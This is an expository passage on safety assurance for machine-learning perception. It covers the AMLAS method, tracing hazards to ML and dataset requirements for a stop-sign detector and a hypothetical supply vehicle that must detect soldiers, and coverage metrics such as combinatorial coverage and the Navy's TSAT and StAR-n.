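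AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), from the University of York, is probably the fullest method for building this chain. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) sets it out in six stages: scope, ML safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage produces documents and one part of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to operate in a stated context. Researchers have applied AMLAS to wildfire alerts, sepsis treatment and pedestrian braking. Hawkins was an author of the wildfire study, while an independent team built the pedestrian-braking case. Paterson and colleagues take these studies as some evidence that the method is applicable, and say they are still evaluating it.

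### From the hazard to the component

The worked example in AMLAS is a car that must recognise stop signs. Engineers first decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles would be acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful human driver. They divide that figure by the number of signs the car will encounter in that distance to get an acceptable probability of missing any one sign. The camera takes many frames of each sign, so the frame rate and the decision software determine in how many frames the sign must be detected. Speed and worst-case braking determine how far away the car must detect it. The result is a requirement to detect a stop sign in 95 per cent of frames within 80 metres. Two more requirements limit false detections to under 1 per cent of frames and position errors to 1.2 metres.

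The same steps work for the supply vehicle, here with invented numbers. Suppose it drives at 8 metres per second (about 29 km/h), brakes on loose gravel at 3 m/s², and needs half a second between taking an image and applying the brakes. Its stopping distance is

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} = 8 \times 0.5 + \frac{8^2}{2 \times 3} \approx 14.7 \text{ metres}.$$

The component must detect a soldier before the vehicle comes within 20 metres, which includes a margin of about 5 metres. If it can detect the soldier from 40 metres, the vehicle takes 2.5 seconds to cover the 20 metres in between, and a camera running at 10 frames a second supplies 25 images in that time. One detection is enough, because the braking code acts on a single box that scores 0.6 or more.

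The requirement should limit the share of whole approaches in which the component misses the soldier, rather than the share of images. If the 25 images in an approach were independent, a component that missed the soldier in 10 per cent of images would miss the soldier in all 25 only once in $10^{25}$ approaches. But neighbouring images are nearly identical, so a component that fails to recognise a soldier lying in a rut will probably fail in all 25. The stop-sign limit on false detections would not suit the supply vehicle, because the car's decision software combines many frames and the supply vehicle's does not. At 10 frames a second, a 1 per cent chance of a false detection per frame would make the supply vehicle brake unnecessarily about every ten seconds.

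| Link | Missed soldier | False detection |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The vehicle keeps moving towards a soldier whom the component has missed | The vehicle brakes hard for nobody, with a truck close behind |
| System safety requirement | The vehicle stops before it reaches a soldier in its path | The vehicle brakes for nobody at most once per 100 km |
| ML performance requirement | P1: in at least 999 of 1,000 approaches, the component returns a box on the soldier, scoring 0.6 or more, before the distance falls to 20 m | P2: on empty track, the component returns a box in the path, scoring 0.6 or more, at most once per 100 km |
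| ML robustness requirement | R1: P1 holds throughout the stated operating conditions | R1: P2 holds throughout the stated operating conditions |

Setting the limit at one miss in 1,000 approaches is a decision about acceptable risk, and the people who collect the data have no authority to make it. If the vehicle meets 20 soldiers a day, this limit allows it to miss one every 50 days. That is hard to defend when a miss can kill, so a real program would probably need a much lower limit or a second sensor.

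### Choosing the measure

AMLAS calls for at least two kinds of ML safety requirement. A performance requirement sets a threshold on a measured quantity, and a robustness requirement specifies the range of conditions in which the threshold must hold. For the stop sign, the conditions are rain, fog, glare, ambient light, how much of the sign is hidden and how badly it is damaged.

If the measure is poorly chosen, a detector can meet its threshold and still fail the safety requirements behind it. Paterson and colleagues translate all three stop-sign requirements into one threshold, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score combines how many objects the detector finds, how many of its detections are right and how well its boxes fit. A detector that found the sign in exactly 90 per cent of frames, with perfect boxes and no false alarms, would score 0.90 and still fail the requirement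 to find it in 95 per cent. Paterson and colleagues require engineers to justify the threshold by showing that it satisfies the original requirements, and they warn that a single value is rarely enough, as their own example illustrates.

Separate thresholds are easier to trace. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a full AMLAS safety case for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs only in a simulator. Its developers started from a requirement to brake "if and only if" a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The "if" covers missed pedestrians, and the "only if" covers braking for pedestrians who aren't there. The resulting requirements include that the pedestrian detection component must miss no more than 7 per cent of pedestrians within 50 metres and produce false positives in no more than 0.1 per cent of images. In 99 per cent of five-image sequences, it must miss a pedestrian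 in no more than one image.

The last of these is stricter than it looks. If misses were independent, a 7 per cent miss rate would satisfy the limit in only about 96 per cent of sequences, and 99 per cent would require a miss rate of about 3.3 per cent. Another SMIRK requirement, 93 per cent accuracy within 80 metres, reuses a figure from an example in the AMLAS guidance. The developers validated it empirically, but it has little connection to a hazard because it was originally only an illustration.

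### What AMLAS asks of the data

The data stage of AMLAS starts with the ML safety requirements and a template for the argument. Engineers first write the data requirements and a report justifying them. They then produce the development data (which includes the training data), the internal test data and the verification data, and log the decisions they make while collecting and processing the data. Finally, they check the data against the requirements, record the results and fill in the argument template.

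AMLAS sorts data requirements by four properties. The stop-sign example includes at least one requirement for each property and the kind of evidence a developer might offer for it.

| Property | Meaning | Requirement in the example | Evidence in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The data represents the operating environment and the system that will use the component | Images resemble those from the car's own camera; all signs are ones found on UK roads | The camera differs but has comparable performance and the same resolution; the images come from Germany, so staff remove irrelevant signs |
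| Completeness | The data contains all the identified features of the operating conditions, for every class | Samples represent each viable combination of the listed features | Heavy rain was too rare, so developers added synthetic images |
| Accuracy | Errors in collection, processing and labelling stay within acceptable limits | Each box contains the entire stop sign, even where something hides part of it | Labellers had training, and reviewers checked a random sample |
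| Balance | Each class has enough samples | Every sign in the Highway Code has the same number of samples | Developers merged rare wildlife signs into one class and discarded surplus speed-limit signs |

This illustrative example shows how easily evidence can fall short of the requirement beside it. The six features have three or four levels each, which makes 1,728 combinations, including impossible ones. The evidence covers only the amount of heavy rain, which is one level of one feature, so a dataset could have plenty of heavy rain but no damaged signs. Also, even after irrelevant German signs are removed, the remaining ones are mostly on the right-hand side of the road, whereas British signs are mostly on the left.

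Different requirements apply to verification data. Paterson and colleagues say it must be relevant and accurate but need not be balanced or complete. The independent team that gathers it should look for realistic cases in which the model might fail.

The justification report has to explain why the data requirements are sufficient, which usually depends on expert judgement. The SMIRK developers relied on a Fagan inspection, a formal review in which reviewers study a document alone and then meet to compare findings. They used the overlap between the reviewers' findings to estimate how many problems remained. If reviewers working separately keep finding the same problems, few are probably left. This is a reasonable way to find mistakes in a document, but it cannot reveal a condition that matters to the network if none of the reviewers thought of it. Paterson and colleagues list as an open question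 how to justify the four properties from a safety perspective.

### A requirement that nobody can check

A first draft for the supply vehicle might read: "The training data shall be representative of all weather conditions in which the vehicle will operate." This requirement clearly derives from R1, and few reviewers would object to it. But no dataset could fail it, because it does not specify which conditions count, how to measure them or how many images of each are enough. Two honest reviewers could look at the same images and disagree about whether they meet the requirement.

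Practitioners described this problem in interviews that Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023) conducted for *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*. The ten interviewees worked on critical ML systems. Most came from five companies in fields such as cars, telecommunications and industrial cameras, and two were academic researchers with industry experience. One function developer described a requirement almost identical to the draft above: "we shall collect data under varying weather conditions. What does that mean?" Another interviewee asked how much of the data should show darkness, rain or snow. A third said that a requirement for images to contain a road left it unclear what properties the road should have.

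Heyn and colleagues identified 17 challenges from the interviews, in six groups: unexplained model decisions, missing conditions for runtime checks (software that monitors the component while it is in use), the overhead of this monitoring, missing guidelines for data selection, unclear design domains and unsuitable safety standards. Eight of the challenges concern training data. Six interviewees said they lacked requirements on variety or criteria for completeness, and five said their companies' safety standards gave no suitable guidance for developing ML models. Some teams selected data by "grown habits" that nobody had properly documented.

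One of the eight challenges is that the design domain depends on the available data. In a proper derivation, the operating conditions determine what data the team collects. If the team instead describes the operating conditions to match the images it already has, the dataset will meet every requirement and the derivation will look perfect. To catch this, a reviewer can check whether the team wrote down the operating conditions before it collected the data.

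Heyn and colleagues interviewed few people, and contacts at the companies suggested whom to interview, so we cannot tell from the study how common each problem is. There is still good reason to believe the problems are real, because the people who described them had tried to write such requirements for their work.

### Writing the check before collecting the data

*Ensuring Dataset Quality for Machine Learning Certification* (Picard, Chapdelaine and colleagues, 2020) proposes three documents for specifying and checking a dataset. The group included engineers from the French companies Safran and Thales and the railway operator SNCF, and its example was a camera system that reads railway light signals. The first document, a dataset definition standard, gives about 50 general recommendations that apply to any project. The second, a dataset requirement specification, states what the particular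 dataset must satisfy. The third, a dataset verification plan, gives a procedure for checking each requirement, either as a program or as instructions for a person.

As a specification, the dataset must have three properties. Validity means that every input-output pair complies with the specification of the intended function, so reviewers have to validate the pairs before training. Completeness means that the dataset represents all foreseeable conditions the system will meet in its working life. Innocuity means that the dataset specifies only the intended function, or that any extra function is harmless.

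Completeness is much harder to establish for camera images than for conventional aviation data. A navigation database is complete when it has, for example, every runway in France. For camera images, engineers must first work out which features matter, and the system requirements rarely list them. Train drivers know that speed affects how well they can read a signal, but temperature, which makes no difference to a driver, might affect a camera and a network. Picard and colleagues therefore follow the light from its source to the sensor and ask at each point what could change the image. On the railway, this method identifies rain, camera vibration and the banking of the track. For the supply vehicle, it would identify mud on the lens, which a requirement about weather would not cover.

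Innocuity gets one sentence and no method. It deserves more, because it is the closest equivalent to the code reviewer's question about unintended functionality. If every soldier in the training images stands beside a truck, the model also learns to associate soldiers with trucks. No requirement calls for that association, and a reviewer who checks the images one at a time will find nothing wrong with any of them.

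The paper gives an example of a check on the sun's elevation, which affects shadows and glare. A short program calculates the elevation from the time and position of each image and counts the images in each band of elevation. It then compares the counts with the distribution in the specification, allowing an error of up to 10 per cent in each band. The program needs the camera's position and an accurate time for each image, which nobody can add afterwards, so Picard and colleagues want the verification plan finished before collection starts.

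### Eight requirements for the supply vehicle

To fix the weather requirement, the program defines light by the sun's elevation, in four bands: above 10 degrees, 0 to 10 degrees, twilight down to 6 degrees below the horizon, and night. It defines rain, fog and dust by their effect on visibility, which an instrument on the vehicle measures in three bands: over 500 metres, 100 to 500 metres, and 40 to 100 metres. Below 40 metres the vehicle must park. The third requirement in the table sets a minimum for each of the 12 combinations of light and visibility.

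| No. | Dataset requirement | Property | Parent | Acceptance check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every image comes from the vehicle's model of camera and lens, mounted 1.6 to 1.8 m above the ground | Relevance | P1, P2 | A script rejects any image whose drive record shows otherwise |
| 2 | In at least 10% of training approaches, dirt covers 5 to 20% of the lens | Completeness | R1 | Staff photograph a white card before and after each drive, and a script measures the dirty area |
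| 3 | The training data has at least 100 approaches, from at least five dates, in each of the 12 combinations of light and visibility | Completeness | R1 | A script counts them from the clock, position and visibility records |
| 4 | Standing, kneeling and prone soldiers each appear in at least 25% of training approaches | Balance | P1 | A script counts the posture labels |
| 5 | Every soldier within 60 m who is at least partly visible has a box around the visible part | Accuracy | P1 | Two people who did not label the data relabel 3,000 random images; one missing box within 40 m fails the dataset |
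| 6 | The verification data has at least 300 km of track with nobody on it | Completeness | P2 | Reviewers check the distance log and confirm that nobody appears |
| 7 | The verification data has at least 3,000 separate approaches, and the share in each combination of light and visibility is within 2 percentage points of the operating plan | Relevance | P1, R1 | A script compares the counts with the plan |
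| 8 | No drive and no individual soldier appears in both the training and the verification data | Independence, which AMLAS requires separately | P1, P2 | A script searches for shared drive and person identifiers |

P1 determines how much verification data is needed. If a component misses a soldier in a fraction $p$ of approaches, the probability that it misses none in $n$ independent approaches is $(1-p)^n$. For $p = 0.001$, this falls below 5 per cent at $n = 2{,}995$. About 3,000 approaches without a miss therefore support the claim that P1 holds with 95 per cent confidence. The same reasoning gives 300 km for P2. A limit ten times stricter would need ten times as many approaches, so the data soon becomes too expensive to collect for very low failure rates.

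Requirements 4 and 7 reflect a disagreement between the two methods. Picard and colleagues recommend that classes appear in the same proportions as in operation unless developers can justify a difference. The stop-sign example in AMLAS specifies equal numbers. The supply vehicle can reasonably do both, in different datasets. Prone soldiers are rare on a track, so the training data needs a higher proportion of them than the vehicle will meet. The verification data needs approaches that resemble those in service, because the calculation above works only under that condition. AMLAS also calls for verification data to concentrate on difficult cases, which would distort the estimate, so the program should keep those cases in a separate set and report their results separately.

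A dataset can fail any of the eight requirements in the table, but the list may still be wrong. Five dates may be too few, and the bands may group together conditions that affect the network differently. None of the requirements mentions clothing, so a dataset in which every soldier wears the same summer uniform would pass them all. Coverage measures would not reveal this omission, because they only show how much of the stated conditions a dataset represents.

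### Tracing the numbers on a motorway

*A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to trace such requirements for a perception component. Its case is a car on a US highway that uses a camera to stay in the centre of its lane. An ML component finds the lane markings, conventional software estimates the car's position from them, and a controller steers.

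The researchers reject an ordinary requirement such as "when lane markings are visible, the detector shall output their positions" because it doesn't specify how well, how often and under what conditions the detector must do so. They replace it with a sentence template that has slots for the context, the condition, the metric, the acceptance limit, the number of inputs to judge it on, the probability of failure and the confidence. They also divide the operating conditions into subsets. Engineers write the performance requirements for one subset, such as sunny weather, then add rain and other variations until the subsets together cover all the conditions that matter to the model. The robustness requirement is that the performance requirements hold in every subset.

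The derivation has four levels. At the top, the car must stay within a safe area with a failure probability below $10^{-8}$ per hour. The perception software must therefore not misjudge the car's sideways position by more than 0.66 metres for more than 143 consecutive frames. This leads to four requirements on the ML component, which cover position errors, false markings, missed markings and long runs of frames without a detection. The lowest level sets four thresholds for the model: accuracy of at least 0.889, recall (the share of real markings it finds) above 0.910, precision (the share of its detections that are real) above 0.995, and mean squared position error below 0.66. A table links every requirement to its parent and to a written justification.

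This is much better than choosing a round number, because a reviewer can see where each threshold came from and dispute it. Some of the links are weak, however. For the accuracy threshold, the researchers assumed that errors in neighbouring frames make further errors more likely, by a factor of 1.05. They calculated that the model could be wrong in at most 2.7 per cent of frames, an accuracy of 0.973. They then relaxed this to 0.889, citing safeguards elsewhere in the system and the results of offline validation. The relaxed figure allows about four times as many errors, and the paper does not show the calculation behind it. The 2.7 per cent is also hard to reproduce. The most obvious reading, in which the failure rate grows by a factor of 1.05 in each of 143 frames, gives a limit below one in a trillion. Shahbeigi and colleagues say that they left the full derivations to later work for lack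 of space.

The position threshold is more plainly wrong, because it limits the mean squared error, which is in square metres. The typical size of an error is the square root of that value, so a value just under 0.66 allows a typical error of about 0.81 metres, more than the 0.66 metres in the parent requirement. The table still records this link as justified, so traceability did not prevent the mistake, though it made it easy to find.

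The paper also assumes a suitable dataset and leaves the derivation of dataset requirements to future work, along with the confidence slot in the template. This gap is common. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) observes that existing surveys often lack concrete demonstrations of tracing from safety goals to measures on a dataset, and offers a framework and a worked case. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) finds a similar gap one step earlier in the derivation, where previous work proposes ways to set performance targets but does not explain how to derive them from the system's safety objectives.

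The missing link matters because gaps in the dataset can cause systematic failures, where a particular input makes the model fail every time until somebody fixes the fault. Shahbeigi and colleagues, who name such gaps as one cause, distinguish these failures from scattered ones, which developers can limit by setting a requirement on an average such as accuracy. They conclude that developers must eliminate systematic failures before deployment, because a low average failure rate does not protect against them. A model could exceed 0.889 accuracy overall and still fail on every wet concrete surface.

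### What a link establishes

Suppose the supply vehicle's program completes the chain without any of these faults, and a reviewer asks why an image of a kneeling soldier at dusk is in the training data. The program can trace the image to requirements 3 and 4, then to P1 and R1, and finally to the hazard of hitting a soldier. As with Aravantinos and Diehl's scheme, the trace shows why the image was included but not whether the network learned to detect kneeling soldiers at dusk.

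In conventional software, a reviewer can read a piece of code and predict what deleting it would do. Deleting the kneeling soldiers from the training data might ruin the network's ability to detect them, or it might make almost no difference because the network learned enough from the standing ones. The only way to find out is to train the network again without them and compare the two networks. Even then, the result would apply only to those two networks, and repeating the comparison for every requirement would take many training runs.

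The AMLAS argument includes the claim that the data requirements are sufficient to ensure "it is possible" to develop a model that satisfies the ML safety requirements. Showing that the developers have produced such a model requires separate evidence from tests on verification data and, where practicable, from formal proof. Using the data argument to replace code analysis therefore goes beyond its role in AMLAS.

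The chain is more useful when followed backwards from a failure. If the finished model misses kneeling soldiers at dusk, the developers can trace the links back to find out whether the dataset failed to meet its requirements or the requirements were too weak. If neither was at fault, the dataset contained the images but the network did not learn from them, and more images of the same kind may not help.

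## Measuring whether the data covers the operating conditions

Coverage is how much of the stated operating conditions a dataset represents. A program has to name the measure it uses, because a claim of coverage means very little without one. The University of York's *Sufficiency of training data*, for example, asks for "sufficient coverage of all operating scenarios" but gives no way to calculate it. Engineers have proposed counting examples per condition, counting combinations of conditions, and measuring distances between examples in a network's learned feature space. These measures can give very different results for the same dataset.

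The supply vehicle's requirements mention only a few conditions. Suppose its engineers now describe every approach to a soldier by six factors.

| Factor | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Ground | Gravel, mud, sand, grass, snow | 5 |
| Light | Sun above 10°, sun at 0 to 10°, twilight, night | 4 |
| Share of the soldier hidden | None, under a quarter, a quarter to a half, over a half | 4 |
| Visibility | Over 500 m, 100 to 500 m, 40 to 100 m | 3 |
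| Direction the soldier faces | Towards the camera, away, left, right | 4 |
| Posture | Standing, kneeling, prone | 3 |

An approach has one value for each factor, so there are 5 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 4 × 3 = 2,880 full combinations.

### Counting examples per condition

The simplest measure sorts the examples into bins and counts them. If a factor has $k$ bins, $n_i$ examples fall in bin $i$, and the program wants at least $m$ in each, then

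$$\text{bin coverage} = \frac{|\{i : n_i \ge m\}|}{k}.$$

Anyone can audit this figure, and it exposes a dataset with no night-time images. It ignores proportions, however. To compare proportions, let $p_i$ be the share of bin $i$ in the target distribution, $q_i$ its share in the dataset, and $n$ the total number of examples. Two common measures are the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence and Cramér's V:

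$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}, \qquad V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{n}}, \quad \text{where } \chi^2 = \sum_i \frac{(n_i - np_i)^2}{np_i}.$$

Both are zero when the dataset matches the target exactly. Here is an invented case for the supply vehicle's light bands.

| | Sun above 10° | Sun at 0 to 10° | Twilight | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating plan | 40% | 20% | 15% | 25% |
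| Dataset | 70% | 15% | 10% | 5% |

Every band contains images, so bin coverage is 100 per cent. The KL divergence is about 0.30 and Cramér's V is 0.64. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) suggests grades for both measures. On its scales, this dataset is just inside "moderate" by KL divergence and a clear "fail" by Cramér's V.

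The same thing happened with real data. Stefani and colleagues scored 1.97 million rows of records from simulated encounters between aircraft. For the relative altitude of the two aircraft, bin coverage was 89.65 per cent, the KL divergence was 1.04 (a fail) and Cramér's V was 0.17 (good). Most of the records lay within 500 feet of zero, while the target distribution extended 2,800 feet on either side. KL divergence and Cramér's V gave different grades for three of the eight parameters.

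Part of the explanation is how each measure handles empty bins. KL divergence becomes infinite if a bin that should contain data has none, so Stefani and colleagues gave every empty bin a share of one in a million. An empty bin that should hold 1 per cent of the data then adds about 0.09 to the score. With a floor of one in a thousand, it would add about 0.02. The researchers fixed and documented the floor, which is good practice, but it still affects the grade.

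They also tried the ordinary chi-squared test, which checks whether chance could explain the difference between the data and the target, but it was useless at this scale. For time to closest approach in the vertical system, the data matched the target almost perfectly, with a Cramér's V of 0.0013, and the test still rejected the match. Since $\chi^2 = nV^2$, any difference will fail the test if the dataset is large enough.

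Stefani and colleagues describe their grades as engineering guidance, not regulatory limits, and they based their targets on expert judgement. A program also has to choose its target to suit the dataset's purpose. The supply vehicle's training data, for example, deliberately over-represents prone soldiers, so a poor match to the operating plan may be intentional.

These comparisons also consider each factor separately, which is a worse weakness for safety. A dataset of 1,800 training approaches could have half with the sun above 10 degrees and the rest divided equally among the other three light bands. If a quarter of the approaches show a prone soldier, all in the brightest band, the dataset can meet the vehicle's requirements on light, visibility and posture but contain no prone soldier at dusk or at night.

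### Counting combinations of conditions

Software testers look for this kind of gap with combinatorial coverage. A $t$-way combination fixes the values of $t$ factors, so "prone at night" is a 2-way combination, or pair. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) defines coverage as the proportion of possible $t$-way combinations that appear in a set:

$$CC_t(D) = \frac{|D_t|}{|U_t|},$$

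where $D_t$ is the set of combinations in the dataset and $U_t$ is the set of all possible ones. For pairs, the supply vehicle's engineers multiply the numbers of values for every two factors and add the results:

$$|U_2| = 5(4+4+3+4+3) + 4(4+3+4+3) + 4(3+4+3) + 3(4+3) + 4 \times 3 = 219.$$

| Size of combination | Possible | Contained in one approach |
|---|---|---|
| Single values | 23 | 6 |
| Pairs | 219 | 15 |
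| Triples | 1,105 | 20 |
| All six factors | 2,880 | 1 |

Each approach contains 15 pairs, so 25 well-chosen approaches can include all 219. A dataset with complete pair coverage could therefore contain under 1 per cent of the full combinations and fewer than half of the triples. The lopsided dataset above lacks three pairs (prone with low sun, with twilight and with night), so if everything else is present it scores 216 out of 219, or 98.6 per cent. The list of missing pairs is much more useful to a reviewer than the percentage, because a dataset can score this high without a single example of a soldier lying down in the dark.

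Some combinations don't need covering. If the vehicle may not drive on snow at night, excluding that pair removes 144 full combinations. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (2026) applies physical constraints and dependencies between parameters to a vertical collision-avoidance system. The method cuts the space to verify by roughly 60 per cent, keeps every safety-relevant combination and lists the uncovered regions. A reviewer would want to check the exclusions as carefully as that list, since wrongly excluding a condition raises the coverage score.

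A single training example is also less informative than a single test of conventional software. Many software faults appear every time a particular combination of inputs occurs, so one test of that combination is enough to find them. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025), from Virginia Tech and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), point out that a model learns through repetition, so one occurrence may not be enough to influence it. The supply vehicle's program could require 100 approaches per pair. Repeating the 25-approach design 100 times would achieve this with 2,500 approaches, whereas collecting 100 for every full combination would take 288,000.

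Even a minimum count leaves room for a misleading association, like the one between soldiers and trucks that Picard and colleagues' "innocuity" requirement ought to exclude. Take 1,000 images, half with a soldier. Trucks appear in 475 of the soldier images and in 25 of the others. All four pairs are present, some of them 25 times, but the truck is still an excellent clue to the soldier. DataEval's *Dataset Bias and Coverage*, part of the documentation for a toolkit for test engineers, measures such links by normalised mutual information. For a label $Y$ and a recorded factor $M$,

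$$I_{\text{norm}}(Y;M) = \frac{I(Y;M)}{\min(H(Y), H(M))}, \qquad I(Y;M) = \sum_{y,m} P(y,m)\log\frac{P(y,m)}{P(y)P(m)},$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The result is 0 when the factor reveals nothing about the label and 1 when it reveals everything possible. In the truck example it is 0.71. A high value warns that the model could learn the shortcut. To find out whether it did, somebody has to test the model.

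### Whether coverage predicts performance

For comparing two datasets, the most useful version of the measure leaves out the universe of possible combinations. Set-difference combinatorial coverage is the share of the combinations in a target dataset $T$ that a source dataset $S$ lacks:

$$SDCC_t(T \setminus S) = \frac{|T_t \setminus S_t|}{|T_t|}.$$

Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) proposed set difference combinatorial coverage to predict how well a model trained on one dataset will work on another. Their evidence came from two sets of images of aircraft in California. *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets* (Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues) reports that one set had 21,151 images and the other 10,849. The model trained on the larger set lost accuracy when tested on the smaller one, but the model trained on the smaller set lost none on the larger.

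Coverage may explain this odd result. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Lanus, Lee and Freeman, 2024), a set of slides, reports that the northern images contained 98 per cent of the southern combinations, but the southern images contained only 88 per cent of the northern ones. The model trained in the south was the one that lost accuracy. However, this is a single pair of datasets, and a random guess would have had an even chance of predicting which model would lose accuracy.

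In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Cody and Lanus (2022) also found support for the measure, using handwritten digits and simple features calculated from the images. Models were more accurate on test images whose feature combinations all appeared in the training set than on images with some combinations missing. The 2024 slides also cite a study in which retraining on a few images chosen to fill coverage gaps gave higher accuracy than retraining on the same number of random images. This is probably the most practical use of the measure, because a program can use it to decide what data to collect next.

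The slides also describe an experiment on RarePlanes, a collection of satellite images of aircraft. The researchers withheld particular conditions from training and tested whether the models did worse on them. Coverage of image resolution, biome and hour of day had a statistically significant effect on all three performance measures. Coverage of season had a significant effect on only one. Coverage of the maximum viewing angle away from vertical had no significant effect on any of them, with p-values between 0.24 and 0.64. The researchers needed trained models to find out which factors had a detectable effect.

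The 2025 pilot study by Lanus and colleagues gives less support for setting a threshold. They varied how unevenly the training data represented combinations, using one open-source dataset and several classical learning algorithms. Performance sometimes rose with the unevenness and sometimes fell. Standard estimates of a feature's importance did not predict the effect, and adding data did not always remove it. The study was small and did not test large vision networks, but its results agree with *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics* (2023), which reports that the usefulness of these measures depends heavily on the dataset.

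*Measures and Metrics of ML Data and Models*, an Army paper by Werner, Schumeg and colleagues, takes a similar position from a system safety perspective. They want to extend MIL-STD-882E's levels of rigor to data, and they list six numerical measures of data quality. They also cite research arguing that nobody can fully evaluate a dataset without considering the performance of the model trained on it. Their project developed ways to degrade a dataset to a chosen quality value so that engineers can see how the system responds. For the supply vehicle, engineers might remove half of the twilight approaches from the training data, retrain the model, and measure the change in how many soldiers it misses. That would give the coverage threshold some connection to the hazard.

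On this evidence, a missing combination of operating conditions is a good reason to collect more data or restrict the vehicle's use, while a high data score is a much weaker reason to trust the model. The 2026 work on collision avoidance has improved how engineers score data, but they still need performance results for the model as well.

### Distance in a learned feature space

Counting conditions requires somebody to record them for every image. The third family of measures avoids this by using a trained network to turn each image into an embedding, a list of $d$ numbers. Similar images should have embeddings that lie close together, so engineers look for images with few neighbours. DataEval, which works with the Pentagon's JATIC suite of test tools, provides two versions of this check.

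The "naive" version calculates a radius from the number of images $n$ and the number of neighbours required, $k$:

$$r = \left(\frac{2k}{n\,B_d}\right)^{1/d}, \qquad B_d = \frac{\pi^{d/2}}{\Gamma(d/2+1)}.$$

Here $B_d$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions, and $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. An image is uncovered if fewer than $k$ others lie within $r$ of it. The formula gives the radius of a ball whose volume is $2k/n$, so the ball should contain about $2k$ images if they fill a cube of side 1 evenly. This does not hold in many dimensions, because most of the ball lies outside the cube. For 2,000 images, 30 neighbours and 128 numbers per image, the radius is about 2.7, but two random points in the cube are typically about 4.6 apart. Practically every image would therefore count as uncovered, however evenly the images were spread.

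The "adaptive" version finds the distance from each image to its $k$-th nearest neighbour and flags the images with the largest distances. In DataEval's worked example, it flagged the most extreme 1 per cent of 2,000 handwritten digits, which pointed to a possible shortage of oddly shaped 2s and 7s. The documentation notes that some of the other flagged digits might be outliers. Because the method flags 1 per cent of any dataset, good or bad, it can help a reviewer decide which images to examine but cannot serve as an acceptance test.

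DataEval's "completeness" measure asks how many directions of the embedding space the data uses. If $\hat\lambda_i$ is the share of the variation along direction $i$, then

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{e^{H}}{d}, \qquad H = -\sum_i \hat\lambda_i \ln \hat\lambda_i.$$

Images that vary equally in 16 of 128 directions, and not at all in the others, score 16/128, or 0.125. DataEval's example is a set of vehicle images taken in urban, suburban and rural daylight. Each setting may have many images, but they all share a sensor, lighting and weather, so they occupy a narrow part of the space. Engineers could learn from a low score that their images are too alike, but not that night images are missing. Reviewers should also check what "completeness" means in any report they receive. In AMLAS it concerns the operating conditions, but one of the measures Werner and colleagues list as completeness counts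 missing values in a table.

All these scores depend on the network that produces the embeddings. If it gives prone soldiers and fallen logs similar embeddings, a dataset full of logs will appear to cover prone soldiers. DataEval warns that a poorly chosen network yields scores that reflect the network's limitations instead of the data's properties.

### Two Navy measures: TSAT and StAR-n

The Navy's ordnance safety organisation funded an attempt to turn such measurements into evidence for weapon safety boards. *Increasing Confidence in Machine Learned (ML) Functional Behavior* (Nagy, 2021) proposed two measures among a larger set of recommended practices. Both concern attributes, the pieces of information a component uses to classify something. Primary attributes are those available in normal operation. Secondary attributes serve as a backup when a sensor fails, a communication link drops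 or an operator enters bad data.

The Training Set Alignment Test (TSAT) checks whether the attributes that matter most in operation also occur most often in the training data. It has six steps:

1. Engineers decide which attributes matter most to the component's function.
2. They group the most important ones as primary.
3. They group the rest as secondary or tertiary.
4. Once the training data exists, they rank the attributes by how often each occurs in it.
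5. They combine the two rankings in a weighted calculation.
6. They judge the result, where 100 per cent is perfect alignment and anything below 25 per cent is extremely poor. Nagy recommends rejecting anything below 50 per cent.

For the calculation, engineers grade $n$ attributes on a scale that ends at $m$. The most important attribute gets $m$, the next $m-1$, and so on down to $m-n+1$. They grade the most frequent attributes in the data in the same way. Nagy compares the weighting to a matched filter, a signal-processing method that multiplies two sequences term by term and adds the products. With importance grades $a_i$ and frequency grades $b_i$, a formula that fits this description is

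$$\alpha = 100 \times \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sum_i a_i^2} \ge 50,$$

where $b_i$ is 0 for an attribute outside the $n$ most frequent. This is a reconstruction, and Nagy's exact weighting may differ. If it is right, the 50 per cent line is very lenient. Suppose the same ten attributes appear in both rankings, graded from 1 to 10. A dataset that ranks them in exactly the wrong order scores 57 per cent, and a random order averages 79 per cent. For any number of attributes graded from 1 to $n$, the reversed order scores $(n+2)/(2n+1)$, which is always more than half. Only a dataset in which important attributes drop out of the ranking altogether could fail. A safety board should therefore ask what a random ranking would score before it accepts any TSAT result.

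The second measure, Source to Attribute Ratios – nth Order Grouping (StAR-n), concerns quantity. For each class of object, engineers calculate

$$\sigma = \frac{\text{primary attributes}}{\text{all attributes}}, \qquad \delta = \frac{\text{primary instances}}{\text{all instances}},$$

where an instance is one training sample. Before the data exists, they draw a ten-by-ten grid with $\sigma$ on the horizontal axis and $\delta$ on the vertical, both running from 0 to 1, and colour its squares. Once they have the data, they plot each class on the grid, and the colour determines what evidence the developers must supply. Engineers can repeat the exercise for secondary and tertiary groups.

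| Zone | Meaning | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The ratio is acceptable | Appropriate groups of training data, success rates and the TSAT results |
| Yellow | The ratio is borderline | The green evidence, plus a justification of why the component can still handle the unexpected |
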